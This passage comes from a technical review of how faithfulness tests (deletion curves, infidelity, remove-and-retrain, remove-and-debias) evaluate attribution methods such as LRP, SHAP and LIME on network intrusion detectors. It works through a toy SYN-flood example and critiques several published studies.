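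Shapley values, the positive-only rule and the bounded-input rule also score 1.5. All of them rank the SYN rate first, and the order of the other two columns doesn't affect the score here. Yet the bounded-input rule treated packet length as evidence for the alarm, while basic LRP treated it as strong evidence against the alarm. The deletion curve depends only on the ranking, so the score doesn't reflect this difference.

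Removing the least relevant columns first does expose it. In this order, a good explanation should keep the score high for as long as possible. With basic LRP, packet length is removed first, then duration, then the SYN rate, and the score goes from 1 to 5, 6 and 0. With the bounded-input rule, duration is removed first, and the score goes from 1 to 2, 6 and 0. The area between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves combines both orders in one number.

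The insertion curve, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised in 2018, starts with every input replaced and restores the most relevant inputs first. It shows whether the top-ranked inputs are enough to produce the score. With the same replacement values, it is the least-relevant-first curve in reverse, so its values for basic LRP are 0, 6, 5, 1.

On three collections of photographs, LRP had larger deletion areas than the plain gradient and a third method called deconvolution. LRP's own developers ran this comparison, and they ranked regions by the size of the gradient, discarding its sign. On the toy alarm, the gradient is (6, −8, −2), so ranking by size puts packet length first. The score then rises to 5 before it falls, and the area is −0.25, worse than the average random order. With the signs kept, the gradient's area would have been 1.5, the same as for the other methods. On one of the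 three photograph collections, the gradient did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to photographs unlike those used in training, but the missing signs may have contributed.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text classifiers in 2020, each use a single cut. If *T* is the set of top-ranked inputs:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with T replaced)

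sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with everything except T replaced)

High comprehensiveness means the detector needed *T*, and sufficiency near zero or below means *T* was enough. For the toy alarm, with the SYN rate as *T*, comprehensiveness is 1 − (−2) = 3 and sufficiency is 1 − 6 = −5. The SYN rate alone gives a higher score than the full flow because the other two columns lower it.

### Testing the size of the attributions

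Setting each column of the toy flow to zero in turn changes the score from 1 to −2, 5 and 2, respectively. The score therefore drops by 3, −4 and −1, where a negative drop is a rise. Basic LRP gives relevances of 6, −4 and −1, which are wrong only for the SYN rate, because removing it switches off h₁.

**Faithfulness correlation**, from Bhatt and colleagues (2020), compares predictions and results over many random sets *S* of inputs:

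corr over S of ( Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

Correlation shows whether larger attributions go with larger changes. For the three single removals, basic LRP has a correlation of 0.99. Correlation ignores scale, and the error on the SYN rate barely affects it.

**Infidelity**, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), measures the error itself, so lower is better:

infidelity = E_I [ ( Σᵢ Iᵢgᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

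Here *I* is a random change subtracted from the input, and *gᵢ* is the attribution per unit of input *i*. When the change sets a column to zero, *Iᵢgᵢ* is the ordinary attribution *φᵢ*. With one column removed at a time, basic LRP has an infidelity of (3² + 0 + 0)/3 = 3 and Shapley values have an infidelity of 1.5, where lower is better. On the same removals, however, basic LRP has the higher correlation, 0.99 against 0.97. If *I* is tiny noise instead, basic LRP has an infidelity of 0, because dividing its relevances by the inputs gives the gradient.

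One version of **monotonicity** starts with every input replaced and restores them from least to most important. The score should not fall at any step. For basic LRP on the toy alarm, the score goes 0, −1, −2, 1, which fails the test because packet length and duration lower the score, just as their negative relevances imply. This version therefore makes sense only for attributions that contain no evidence against the verdict. Another version ranks inputs by the size of their attributions and by the size of their effects, and correlates the two rankings. Basic LRP gets 0.5 on this version, because packet length has the larger effect (4 against 3) but the smaller attribution (4 against 6). *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) includes monotonicity among its measures, and readers of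 such a study need to know which version it used.

### The replacement value is part of the test

An engineer who thinks no real flow resembles a row of zeros might instead replace each column with 0.5, its value in the benign flow used earlier as a baseline. Replacing the SYN rate still lowers the score from 1 to −2. Replacing packet length or duration doesn't change the score, since both are already 0.5. The falls in score are therefore 3, 0 and 0, instead of 3, −4 and −1 with zeros.

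| Attribution | Deletion area, zeros | Infidelity, zeros | Correlation, zeros | Correlation, benign values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | 1.5 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Shapley values, zero reference | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Positive-only LRP | 1.5 | 7 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bounded-input LRP | 1.5 | 8.4 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Basic LRP has the best correlation when removed columns are replaced with zeros, and positive-only LRP has the best when they are replaced with benign values, although the alarm, the detector and the attributions are the same. Both replacements are valid, but using zeros measures what a column adds to an empty row, while using benign values measures what separates this flow from an ordinary one. A faithfulness score is therefore incomplete if the paper doesn't report the replacement value.

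Some replacement values also favour a particular method. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline divides the change in score between a row of zeros and the flow among the columns, so a test that removes columns by zeroing them suits it better than one that inserts benign values. Samek and colleagues used random pixel values to avoid depending on a single replacement. They counted a region as relevant only if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. In a flow table, however, random values would often break the rules that link the columns.

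### Unfamiliar inputs

Any fixed replacement can make the row unlike the data the detector learned from, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues turn this into a formal result about faithfulness scores. If two detectors give the same outputs on every row that obeys the protocol rules, any explanation and test confined to such rows must give them the same score. This guarantee no longer holds once a test uses rows that break the rules. For example, one detector could be a copy of another with the term 10 · ReLU(mean length − maximum length) added to its score. The mean never exceeds the maximum in real traffic, so the two detectors always agree there. But a removal test that sets the maximum to zero makes the added term positive, and the two detectors can then get very different faithfulness scores for the same explanation.

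Retraining is the best-known reply. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their procedure remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a model and compute attributions for every training and test input.
2. In each input, replace the top-ranked share, for example 10%, 30% or 50%, with an average value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training data. Hooker and colleagues trained five each time.
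4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test data. The better the explanation, the further the accuracy should fall.

The retrained models have learned that the average value carries no information, so its unfamiliarity no longer lowers their accuracy. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the original model's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but models retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from unfamiliar images rather than lost information.

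In ROAR, three popular methods did worse than random rankings: the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient). Two methods that use the squares or the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image did much better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

The price is computation, since every method and every removal level needs its own set of trained models. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, avoid it with remove-and-debias, or ROAD, which fills the gaps with plausible values instead. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise:

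x_missing = 1/6 · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations are solved together. On small photographs, the rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining were nearly unrelated when a fixed value replaced the removed pixels. The rank correlations were 0.15 and 0.09 for the two removal orders, and rose to 0.84 and 0.94 with noisy imputation. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

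Neighbouring columns in a flow table may be unrelated, so averaging them would be meaningless. The natural counterpart is to predict a missing column from the remaining columns, which raises a problem discussed below. A detector trained with randomly masked columns, as Madsen and colleagues trained their language model, would need neither retraining nor imputation.

### What retraining measures

ROAR does not test the detector that produced the explanation, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise states that deletion without retraining measures one particular model, while ROAR indicates which features of the dataset matter.

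A faithful explanation of the port-only Heartbleed detector ranks the port as the most important feature. ROAR deletes the port from every flow and trains a new detector, which can learn to recognise the attack by the server's oversized replies instead. Accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the faithful explanation a bad score.

Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on an artificial dataset with 16 inputs, of which only 4 carried information about the label. They ranked the other 12 as most important. Without retraining, deleting those 12 quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR detected the bad ranking. But all 16 inputs also contained a shared random disturbance, and a linear model fitted to them uses the 12 to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other 4. The original model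 therefore did depend on those 12, and the test without retraining correctly showed this. A traffic detector might similarly use the total load on a link to judge whether a SYN rate is high for that time of day, though the load alone carries no information about attacks.

The dependence on the data also lets an explanation improve its score while becoming less faithful to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with a two-input example. Each input is a coin flip, and the label equals the first. Suppose half of the models use the first input, half use the second, and the explanation always ranks the input that the model uses on top. Half of the time, deleting the top-ranked input leaves the label predictable from the other one. An explanation that ranks the first input on top for every model carries no information about the model, but deleting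 that input always removes all information about the label. Its ROAR score is therefore perfect, and higher than that of the faithful explanation.

Their experiments suggest that this happens in practice. Blurring attribution maps, without using the model or the image, improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurred maps mark solid patches, and deleting a solid patch removes more of a photographed object than deleting scattered pixels does. When they deleted a random half of each bird photograph and retrained the model, accuracy was 71% if the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. Removal tests on a byte-level traffic detector could have the same bias, which would favour explanations that highlight unbroken runs of bytes.

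Hooker and colleagues reply that when accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is fair, because if no new model can match the original's accuracy without certain inputs, the original must have used at least some of them. But if accuracy does not fall, the test does not show whether the original used the removed inputs.

### Correlated columns

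When two features are correlated, removing one may not change a detector's output, even if the detector uses that feature. The earlier detector raised the Heartbleed alarm if it found either the port or the oversized reply. Replacing only one of them changes nothing, so a deletion test can make both look useless until it has removed both. With retraining, the same problem can occur even if the original detector used only one of the features, because the new model can learn to use the other.

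Hooker and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy at many removal levels and looking for a sudden drop, which would mark the point where the last of a group of redundant features is removed. This worked on their artificial data. In a flow table with dozens of columns computed from the same packets, the drop may come only when hardly any columns are left under any ranking, which would make it difficult to compare the rankings.

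Better imputation makes a removal test less accurate when columns duplicate each other, because a realistic replacement value restores the information the test is meant to remove. Suppose that a detector uses only the mean packet length, and the test imputes that value from the remaining columns. These include the average packet size, which is almost identical, so the imputed value is almost exactly the original. The detector's score doesn't change, and the only column it uses appears to have no effect.

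Removing correlated columns as a group resolves the conflict but loses detail. The test can then show that packet size mattered, but not whether the detector used the mean or the maximum. Someone also has to decide which columns belong in each group, and packet size is also correlated with byte counts and rates.

### Encoding the answer in the choice of features

An explanation can also score well if its choice of features reveals the verdict. Suppose an explainer always highlights duration for attacks and packet length for benign flows. A second model, trained on rows that contain only the highlighted column, learns that any row with a duration is an attack. It classifies every flow correctly without using the values, so the highlighted columns look perfectly sufficient.

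*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) studies methods in which one network learns to select inputs while another learns to predict from the selection. It shows that training can lead the first network to encode the class in its choice of inputs. If there are at least as many inputs as classes, selecting one input per example is enough to do this. The usual penalty on long explanations makes training favour this solution.

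LRP has no selector to train, but its relevance starts from the score of a chosen class, so the ranking can still depend on the model's prediction. Rong and colleagues tested for this kind of leak in integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They trained a network only on black-and-white masks marking the pixels that an explanation had ranked highly. For one version of integrated gradients, the network's accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

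They describe the leak with an identity from information theory. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and *x′* the altered input, and let *I* stand for shared information:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is what the remaining values contribute, which the test should measure. The second is what the mask itself reveals. The third cancels the second if the mask's position cannot be inferred from the altered input, but it drops to zero if every removed pixel has the same recognisable value.

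Information leaked by the mask keeps accuracy high in both removal orders. This makes an explanation look worse when the most relevant pixels are removed first and better when the least relevant are removed first. As expected, the version of integrated gradients with leaky masks ranked last of four in the first case and top in the second. With noisy imputation, which hides the mask, it ranked top in both. In tests with retraining, noisy imputation also raised the rank correlation between the two orders across all eight methods, from −0.01 to 0.61.

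Masks are easy to spot in flow tables. For example, if a test sets all of a flow's protocol columns to zero, a retrained detector can recognise the removal. Drawing a replacement protocol from real flows would hide the removal better, provided that the protocol-specific columns change to match.

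## Results of removal tests on network intrusion detectors

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, proposed six criteria for judging explanations of security models. Descriptive accuracy is a removal test that measures how far the model's accuracy falls when the top-ranked features are removed. The other five are whether the explanation is concentrated in a few features (sparsity), whether repeated runs give the same explanation (stability), how long it takes to produce (efficiency), whether an attacker can distort it (robustness), and whether the method can explain every input (completeness). Completeness here does not mean that attributions add up to the model's score.

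Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, applied the six criteria to intrusion detection. They report that the 2020 study compared LRP with plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA on networks that detect Android malware and vulnerabilities in program code. The 2020 study is early evidence about LRP in security, but it doesn't show how well LRP works on dozens of columns computed from the same packets.

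### LRP on three intrusion datasets

Arreche and Abdallah compared LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which they call white-box methods because all three use the network's weights. LIME and SHAP are black-box methods in this terminology. They trained a fully connected network on each of three datasets, including RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, which contains real traffic from a Romanian academic network.

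| Dataset | Flows or connections | Columns | Classes | Units in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 2.8 million | 78 | 7 | 7 |
| NSL-KDD | 149,000 | 41 | 5 | 5 |
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | 31.4 million | 29 | 3 | 128, 64 and 32 |

The first two networks each have only one hidden layer, which is hardly larger than the toy SYN-flood detector's, so the results may not carry over to deeper detectors.

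The set-up also makes the three methods hard to compare. LRP and integrated gradients came from one software package and DeepLIFT from another, the SHAP library. The paper doesn't name the LRP rule, although in the toy example the choice of rule alone turned packet length from evidence against the alarm into evidence for it. The paper ranked the columns for a whole dataset by adding up each column's LRP or integrated-gradients scores over many flows, so a column that gets 6 on half of the flows and −6 on the other half totals 0 and looks irrelevant. The DeepLIFT ranking came from SHAP's summary plot, which normally averages the absolute values of the scores and would put the same column near the top.

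The descriptive accuracy test removed more and more of the top-ranked columns, then trained and tested a network on the rest. Like remove-and-retrain, this measures what a new network can learn without those columns, not whether the original network used them. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, accuracy fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 with the rankings from LRP and integrated gradients. It also fell on NSL-KDD, most clearly with LRP. On CIC-IDS-2017, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.79 with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, but stayed level or rose with LRP.

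They report no comparison with a random ranking, so we can't tell how much accuracy would have fallen if they had dropped the same number of columns at random. Accuracy can also stay high when a detector misses rare attacks. If 80% of the flows in a dataset are benign, a detector that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 0.80.

In Arreche and Abdallah's lists of top features for CIC-IDS-2017, LRP and integrated gradients rank the same ten columns highest, in the same order. Removing the top five or ten therefore leaves the same data whichever method supplied the ranking. If the two curves already differ there, either training varied by chance or the lists and the curves come from different runs. Arreche and Abdallah offer other explanations for the odd LRP curve, suggesting that all the columns contribute almost equally or that relationships among them keep accuracy high. The identical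 lists don't independently confirm either method, since the two calculations can coincide on ReLU networks.

The two methods also chose the same ten columns on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, in a slightly different order. Both ranked the total number of exported flows first and the system's uptime at the flow's last packet second. These values probably grow as the recording goes on, so they indicate when a flow occurred. If the attacks ran at particular times, a detector could recognise them by the time alone, and these columns would be shortcuts. An engineer would want to know this before deploying the detector, so the ranking is more useful here than the accuracy curve, which only shows that the top columns carry information about the labels.

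The sparsity results are weak evidence about faithfulness. Integrated gradients and LRP concentrated their scores in fewer columns on CIC-IDS-2017 and NSL-KDD, and DeepLIFT did so by a small margin on the third dataset. Arreche and Abdallah rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 before counting the low ones. If the totals kept their signs, rescaling set the column with the strongest evidence against a class to 0, and it counted as unimportant.

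In three repeated explanations of a single flow, every method gave the same top features. Rankings for whole datasets varied more. On CIC-IDS-2017, three runs shared 13 of the top 20 features for LRP, 12 for DeepLIFT and 11 for integrated gradients. A removal curve based on the ranking from one run might therefore have looked different with the ranking from another.

Explaining 10,000 flows from CIC-IDS-2017 took 0.9 seconds with LRP, 0.4 with integrated gradients and 1,324 with DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass after running the baseline, so the delay probably comes from the SHAP library's implementation. On another deep detector, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that an explanation took 0.01 milliseconds with DeepLIFT and 0.7 with integrated gradients.

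To test robustness, Arreche and Abdallah adapted an attack that other researchers had designed to fool LIME and SHAP. When a model relied on one chosen feature, all three methods ranked that feature first. Arreche and Abdallah then trained an adversarial model with an extra column of random values, meant to draw the explanations away from the chosen feature. With this model, on NSL-KDD, LRP placed the chosen feature among its top three in fewer than 10% of cases. Integrated gradients did best overall. A low rank for the chosen feature could mean that the explanation failed, or it could correctly show that the new model relied on the random column. The test can't show which without separate evidence of what the model used.

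### What access to the weights guarantees

Access to a model's weights removes one source of error from white-box explanations, since a backward pass doesn't depend on which altered flows a program happened to sample. But each explanation is still a summary with one number per column, and eight LRP rules gave eight different summaries of the toy detector from the same weights. In Arreche and Abdallah's study, LRP and DeepLIFT share only six of their top ten columns on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, and the column that LRP ranks first is tenth for DeepLIFT. Arreche and Abdallah argue that white-box explanations are more reliable because each one is "not an approximation but the model itself", but if that were true, the two lists would match.

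They also claim, following Warnecke and colleagues, that white-box methods are complete by nature. On this view, knowing the weights ensures a valid explanation for every flow, and a wrong explanation means something is wrong with the model. They tested completeness anyway, to compare the results with their earlier study of LIME and SHAP. For 100 flows of each class, they moved the top-ranked column from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then did the same with the second-ranked column. They counted an explanation as valid if the predicted class changed at any point. The table gives the lowest and highest share of valid explanations across the classes of each dataset.

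| Method | RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 | CIC-IDS-2017 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 96–100% | 0–97% | 5–33% |
| Integrated gradients | 84–95% | 0–83% | 3–46% |
| DeepLIFT | 0–24% | 43–100% | 3–30% |

LRP passed for all 100 port scans in the first dataset and for none of the 100 in the second. Methods that are complete by nature should not produce such results. Arreche and Abdallah attribute the failures to memory limits, which allowed them to alter only two columns per flow, and they still claim on theoretical grounds that the methods are complete by nature. But if every failed explanation is taken as a sign of a faulty model, no result could count against that claim.

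The test is also a poor measure of validity. Suppose the toy detector raises an alarm whenever its score is above 0. For the flagged flow, lowering the SYN rate to 0 brings the score to −2, raising the packet length to 1 brings it to −3, and raising the duration to 1 brings it to 0. Each change cancels the alarm, so every possible ranking of the three columns passes. Now suppose a detector raises an alarm if it finds any of three signs of an attack, and a flow shows all three. The alarm remains after the top two are changed, so even a faithful explanation fails.

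Arreche and Abdallah rate LRP best or joint best on four of the six criteria, including completeness, but they advise against using any of the three methods in a live system yet.

### Alerts from a university's security team

Kalakoti and colleagues studied an LSTM that classifies alerts, rather than flows, as important or irrelevant. The alerts came from Suricata, an intrusion detection program that relies on hand-written signatures, and were collected at Tallinn University of Technology over 60 days in 2022. The LSTM misclassified 15 of 4,000 test alerts. The researchers explained its classifications of 2,000 test alerts with four methods, which did not include LRP.

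| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Share of analysts' features in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT scores best in every column of the table, but integrated gradients ranks very differently on the first two measures. The paper's formula for monotonicity compares two inputs, but its discussion of the results describes adding features in order of importance and watching the probability. The paper also doesn't state which baseline value replaced the removed features.

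The results may also depend on the output they measured, the softmax probability, which hardly moves when a network is very confident. If one of two class scores leads the other by 10, halving the lead lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. A removal can therefore halve the evidence for an alert's class and still seem to have almost no effect.

For the last column, analysts at the university named five features they use to judge an alert, including how often its signature fires per day and whether a clustering program marks its alert group as unusual. On average, DeepLIFT's top five features included 3.4 of these, and integrated gradients' included 1.7. Kalakoti and colleagues say that this overlap validates the explanations. It shows that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful, because a program that always listed the analysts' five features would score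 perfectly without using the network at all. People had labelled the training alerts as important or irrelevant, so the network may well have learned to rely on what analysts look at. In that case, a match would be evidence that the network uses sensible features, provided that another test shows the explanations are faithful.

They also calculated the share of the total attribution that fell on the five features. DeepLIFT's share averaged 0.78, with a standard deviation of 25. This average means little because positive and negative attributions can nearly cancel, which leaves a total close to zero and makes the share very large.

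### Learning which bytes to keep

Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025), in *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*, find explanations by optimisation. Their method, Traffic-Explainer, gives each byte in a packet sequence a mask value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the byte's internal representation by it. It adjusts the mask to make the classifier's original prediction as likely as possible, then reports the bytes with the highest values. The aim is to maximise the information that the masked input *X̂* shares with the prediction *Y*:

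I(Y; X̂) = H(Y) − H(Y | X̂)

Here *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the prediction, and *H(Y | X̂)* is the uncertainty that remains once the masked input is known. The mask affects only the second term, so the program minimises that term. Ponraj and colleagues use the method to find the bytes that identify an application or a country. They also apply it to traceroutes, which record the delay at each step of a packet's route, to infer which submarine cable the traffic used.

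According to its abstract, Traffic-Explainer improves on existing explanation methods by about 42%, but the abstract doesn't specify those methods or the measure. If the measure is how well the selected bytes preserve the prediction, a comparison with LRP would favour Traffic-Explainer because Traffic-Explainer, unlike LRP, is optimised for it.

Keeping only certain bytes can also preserve a prediction that would not change if those bytes were removed. Ponraj and colleagues reason that a byte explains a prediction well if removing it sharply lowers the prediction's probability. In the detector that raised the Heartbleed alarm for either the port or an oversized reply, the port alone is enough to preserve the alarm. A mask that keeps only the port would therefore be ideal by their objective, even though removing the port alone changes nothing.

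### Keeping queries within the rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues focused their audit on explainers that query the detector with rows that no network would carry. They call a row rule-valid if it satisfies every declared rule, such as "the maximum is at least the mean" or "a UDP flow has no TCP flags".

A row that satisfies the rules can still combine values that never occur together in the data, or that no set of packets could produce. For example, a row with three packets, a mean length of 400 bytes and a total of 1,000 bytes passes if the rules don't require the total to equal the count times the mean. El-Mahmoud and colleagues treat realism and reconstructability as separate tests, which they did not run.

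The main theorem generalises the earlier result on removal tests. If two detectors give the same output on every rule-valid row, a method that queries only those rows must explain them identically. The proof follows the method's queries in order. With the same random seed, the first query is the same for both detectors, so it returns the same output and leads to the same second query. This continues until the method has the same record for both. If the output for a rule-breaking row affects the explanation, the explanation may depend on behaviour that no permitted flow can trigger.

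For methods that sample at random, the probability that the two explanations differ is at most the probability that a run includes a rule-breaking row. This bound is useful only if such rows are extremely rare. If one row in a thousand breaks a rule, more than 99% of LIME runs with 5,000 rows will contain at least one such row. The theorem also guarantees only that explanations are consistent, not that they are faithful, since a method that ranked the port first for every detector would satisfy it.

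The audit compares standard versions of four explainers with protocol-aware versions:

- **LIME** draws a protocol for each altered flow, takes categorical values that occur with that protocol, adds noise to the other columns and repairs the row before the detector scores it.
- **SHAP** fills in absent columns from benign flows. Only KernelSHAP, which works by sampling, also repairs the resulting rows.
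- **Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT** start from a training row near the detector's decision threshold instead of a row of zeros. Integrated gradients move the continuous columns along a straight line, then switch the categorical ones in single jumps.

Repairing inconsistent rows makes the results harder to interpret. If altering one column leaves a row's mean above its maximum, the program has to change one of the two values. The test may then alter both columns, in which case the detector's response can't be attributed to either one alone.

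El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol-aware version of integrated gradients still doesn't guarantee a path that follows the rules. Suppose the baseline is a UDP flow, the flagged flow is TCP, and the method treats TCP flag counts as continuous. It then raises the flag counts before switching the protocol, so it queries UDP flows that have TCP flags along the way. A baseline with the same protocol would avoid this, but the researchers don't report whether they used one.

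### How the rankings of explainers changed

El-Mahmoud and colleagues ran both versions on four datasets with a deep detector and two tree-based models (a random forest and XGBoost). Faithfulness is the correlation between the size of the attributions and the fall in score when averages replace the top-ranked columns. Repeatability is the overlap between the top features of repeated explanations, where 1 is a perfect match. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

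| Model and explainer | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, protocol-aware | Repeatability, standard | Repeatability, protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep detector, SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deep detector, integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deep detector, DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deep detector, LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
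| Random forest, LIME | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

SHAP remains the best explainer of the deep detector and LIME the worst, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT swap places. An engineer's choice between these two would therefore depend on how the study built its queries. The study doesn't report how much its results vary from run to run, so chance might explain gaps such as the one between 0.51 and 0.57.

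LIME's coefficient changed sign in five of 12 comparisons, and one of those changes was an improvement. For the deep detector, it rose from −0.05 to 0.20 on NSL-KDD, but fell from 0.50 to −0.05 on CIC-IDS-2017, from 0.19 to −0.14 on UNSW-NB15, and from positive to negative on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. For XGBoost, it fell from 0.31 to −0.07 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. For the random forest, it stayed positive on all four datasets.

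A negative coefficient does not necessarily mean that an explanation is unfaithful, because the measure ignores the signs of the attributions but keeps the signs of the score changes. Zeroing the toy alarm's three columns one at a time lowers the score by 3, −4 and −1. An explanation that predicts these changes exactly has attributions of size 3, 4 and 1. The correlation between these sizes and the changes is −0.25, because the largest attribution belongs to a column whose removal raises the score. If the study compared columns in this way, an explanation could predict the effect of each single removal perfectly and still get a negative coefficient.

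The test also conflicts with the theorem, because replacing columns with averages can produce rule-breaking rows, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Protocol-aware LIME fits its model only to rule-valid rows but is then tested on rows that can break the rules. This mismatch may have lowered its scores, but it can't be the only factor, since LIME's average for the random forest improved under the same test.

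On UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, standard LIME had perfect repeatability for all three models. The protocol-aware version averaged only 0.575 in these six cases, which the study presents as revealing hidden variability. In all six cases on NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017, the protocol-aware version was more repeatable. With the random forest on NSL-KDD, for example, repeatability rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Following protocol rules therefore doesn't always make LIME less stable. Standard LIME's perfect scores are also surprising because it samples at random, and the study has no record of the samples that could explain them.

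The new baselines helped DeepLIFT and integrated gradients in another test. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed flows slightly to fool the deep detector, repaired them and compared the explanations before and after. With the new baselines, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations point in the same direction, rose from −0.02 to 0.45 for DeepLIFT and from 0.21 to 0.41 for integrated gradients. It fell for LIME and SHAP.

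### Agreement between explainers

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared explanations from 12 combinations of model and explainer, giving 66 pairs per dataset. The average rank correlation between two explanations was only 0.26 to 0.31, depending on the dataset. The average overlap between their top five features was 0.17 to 0.32, so a feature in one top five was usually missing from the other. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because two models can rely on different features, but LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14 on NSL-KDD even when they explained the same deep detector.

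Protocol-aware explanations agreed with one another more than standard ones did, with an average correlation of 0.37 versus 0.22. The closest pair was integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with a correlation of 0.97 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Both were applied to the same detector, with baselines chosen by the same rule, so El-Mahmoud and colleagues don't take the agreement as a sign that either is correct.

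Studies also rank the explainers differently. DeepLIFT came first and integrated gradients last on the alert classifier in Tallinn. On the deep detector with standard settings, integrated gradients beat DeepLIFT, and LIME came last. The networks, the data and the way of removing features all differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but an engineer can't use either ranking to pick an explainer for a new detector.

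On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the audit also compared explanations with predefined sets of six to eight columns that it treats as typical of each attack. For seven attacks, the best combination of explanation method and detector had between 40% and 63% of the set among its top 15 columns. Protocol-aware LIME on the deep detector had 6% on average. Picking 15 of the roughly 80 columns at random would find about 19%. Like the Tallinn analysts' features, these sets measure how plausible an explanation is.

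El-Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record the queries, so nobody knows how often the standard explainers, or the faithfulness test itself, broke a rule. They also acknowledge leaving out details needed to repeat the study: the exact rules for each dataset, the data splits, the random seeds and the explainers' settings. They have not tested attackers who adapt to the repair step. They plan to separate the effects of sampling, baselines and repair in later experiments.

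### What the rules mean for LRP

The audit did not test LRP, but its argument also applies to LRP. LRP runs the detector once, on the flagged flow. If the rules are correct, a real flow obeys them, so LRP never runs the detector on an input that breaks them. Standard LIME doesn't guarantee this, and neither do integrated gradients or DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros.

However, this guarantees less than it seems to. LRP reads the detector's weights and internal values, so the theorem promises matching explanations only for detectors that match internally as well. Suppose a flow table has columns for the largest packet, the smallest packet and the range between them, in kilobytes, and compare two detectors:

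- C = 2 × largest
- D = 2 × range + 2 × smallest

The range is always the largest packet size minus the smallest, so C and D give the same score to every rule-valid flow. For a flow whose largest packet is 1 and smallest is 0.25, both score 2. Basic LRP assigns all of C's score to the largest packet, but divides D's into 1.5 for the range and 0.5 for the smallest packet. Both explanations describe the calculation correctly, although the two detectors can't be told apart by their scores on real flows. LIME or SHAP would give the same explanation for both if they used only rule-valid rows and the same random seed. LRP's explanations are more useful to an engineer inspecting the network's weights, but the difference between them is irrelevant to an analyst who wants to know how the detector responds to real traffic.

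Some LRP rules also depend on impossible flows without running them through the detector. In the toy detector's first hidden unit, the bounded-input rule compares the real flow with one that has the minimum SYN rate and the maximum packet length. That flow would not appear in a record of the detector's queries.

Removal tests of LRP, like those of any other method, alter the flow and can produce rows that break the rules relating its columns. A test designed to respect these rules would replace related columns together, take the new values from a real flow with the same protocol, and report how many of the resulting rows still break a rule.

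## Tests that change the model or slightly change the input

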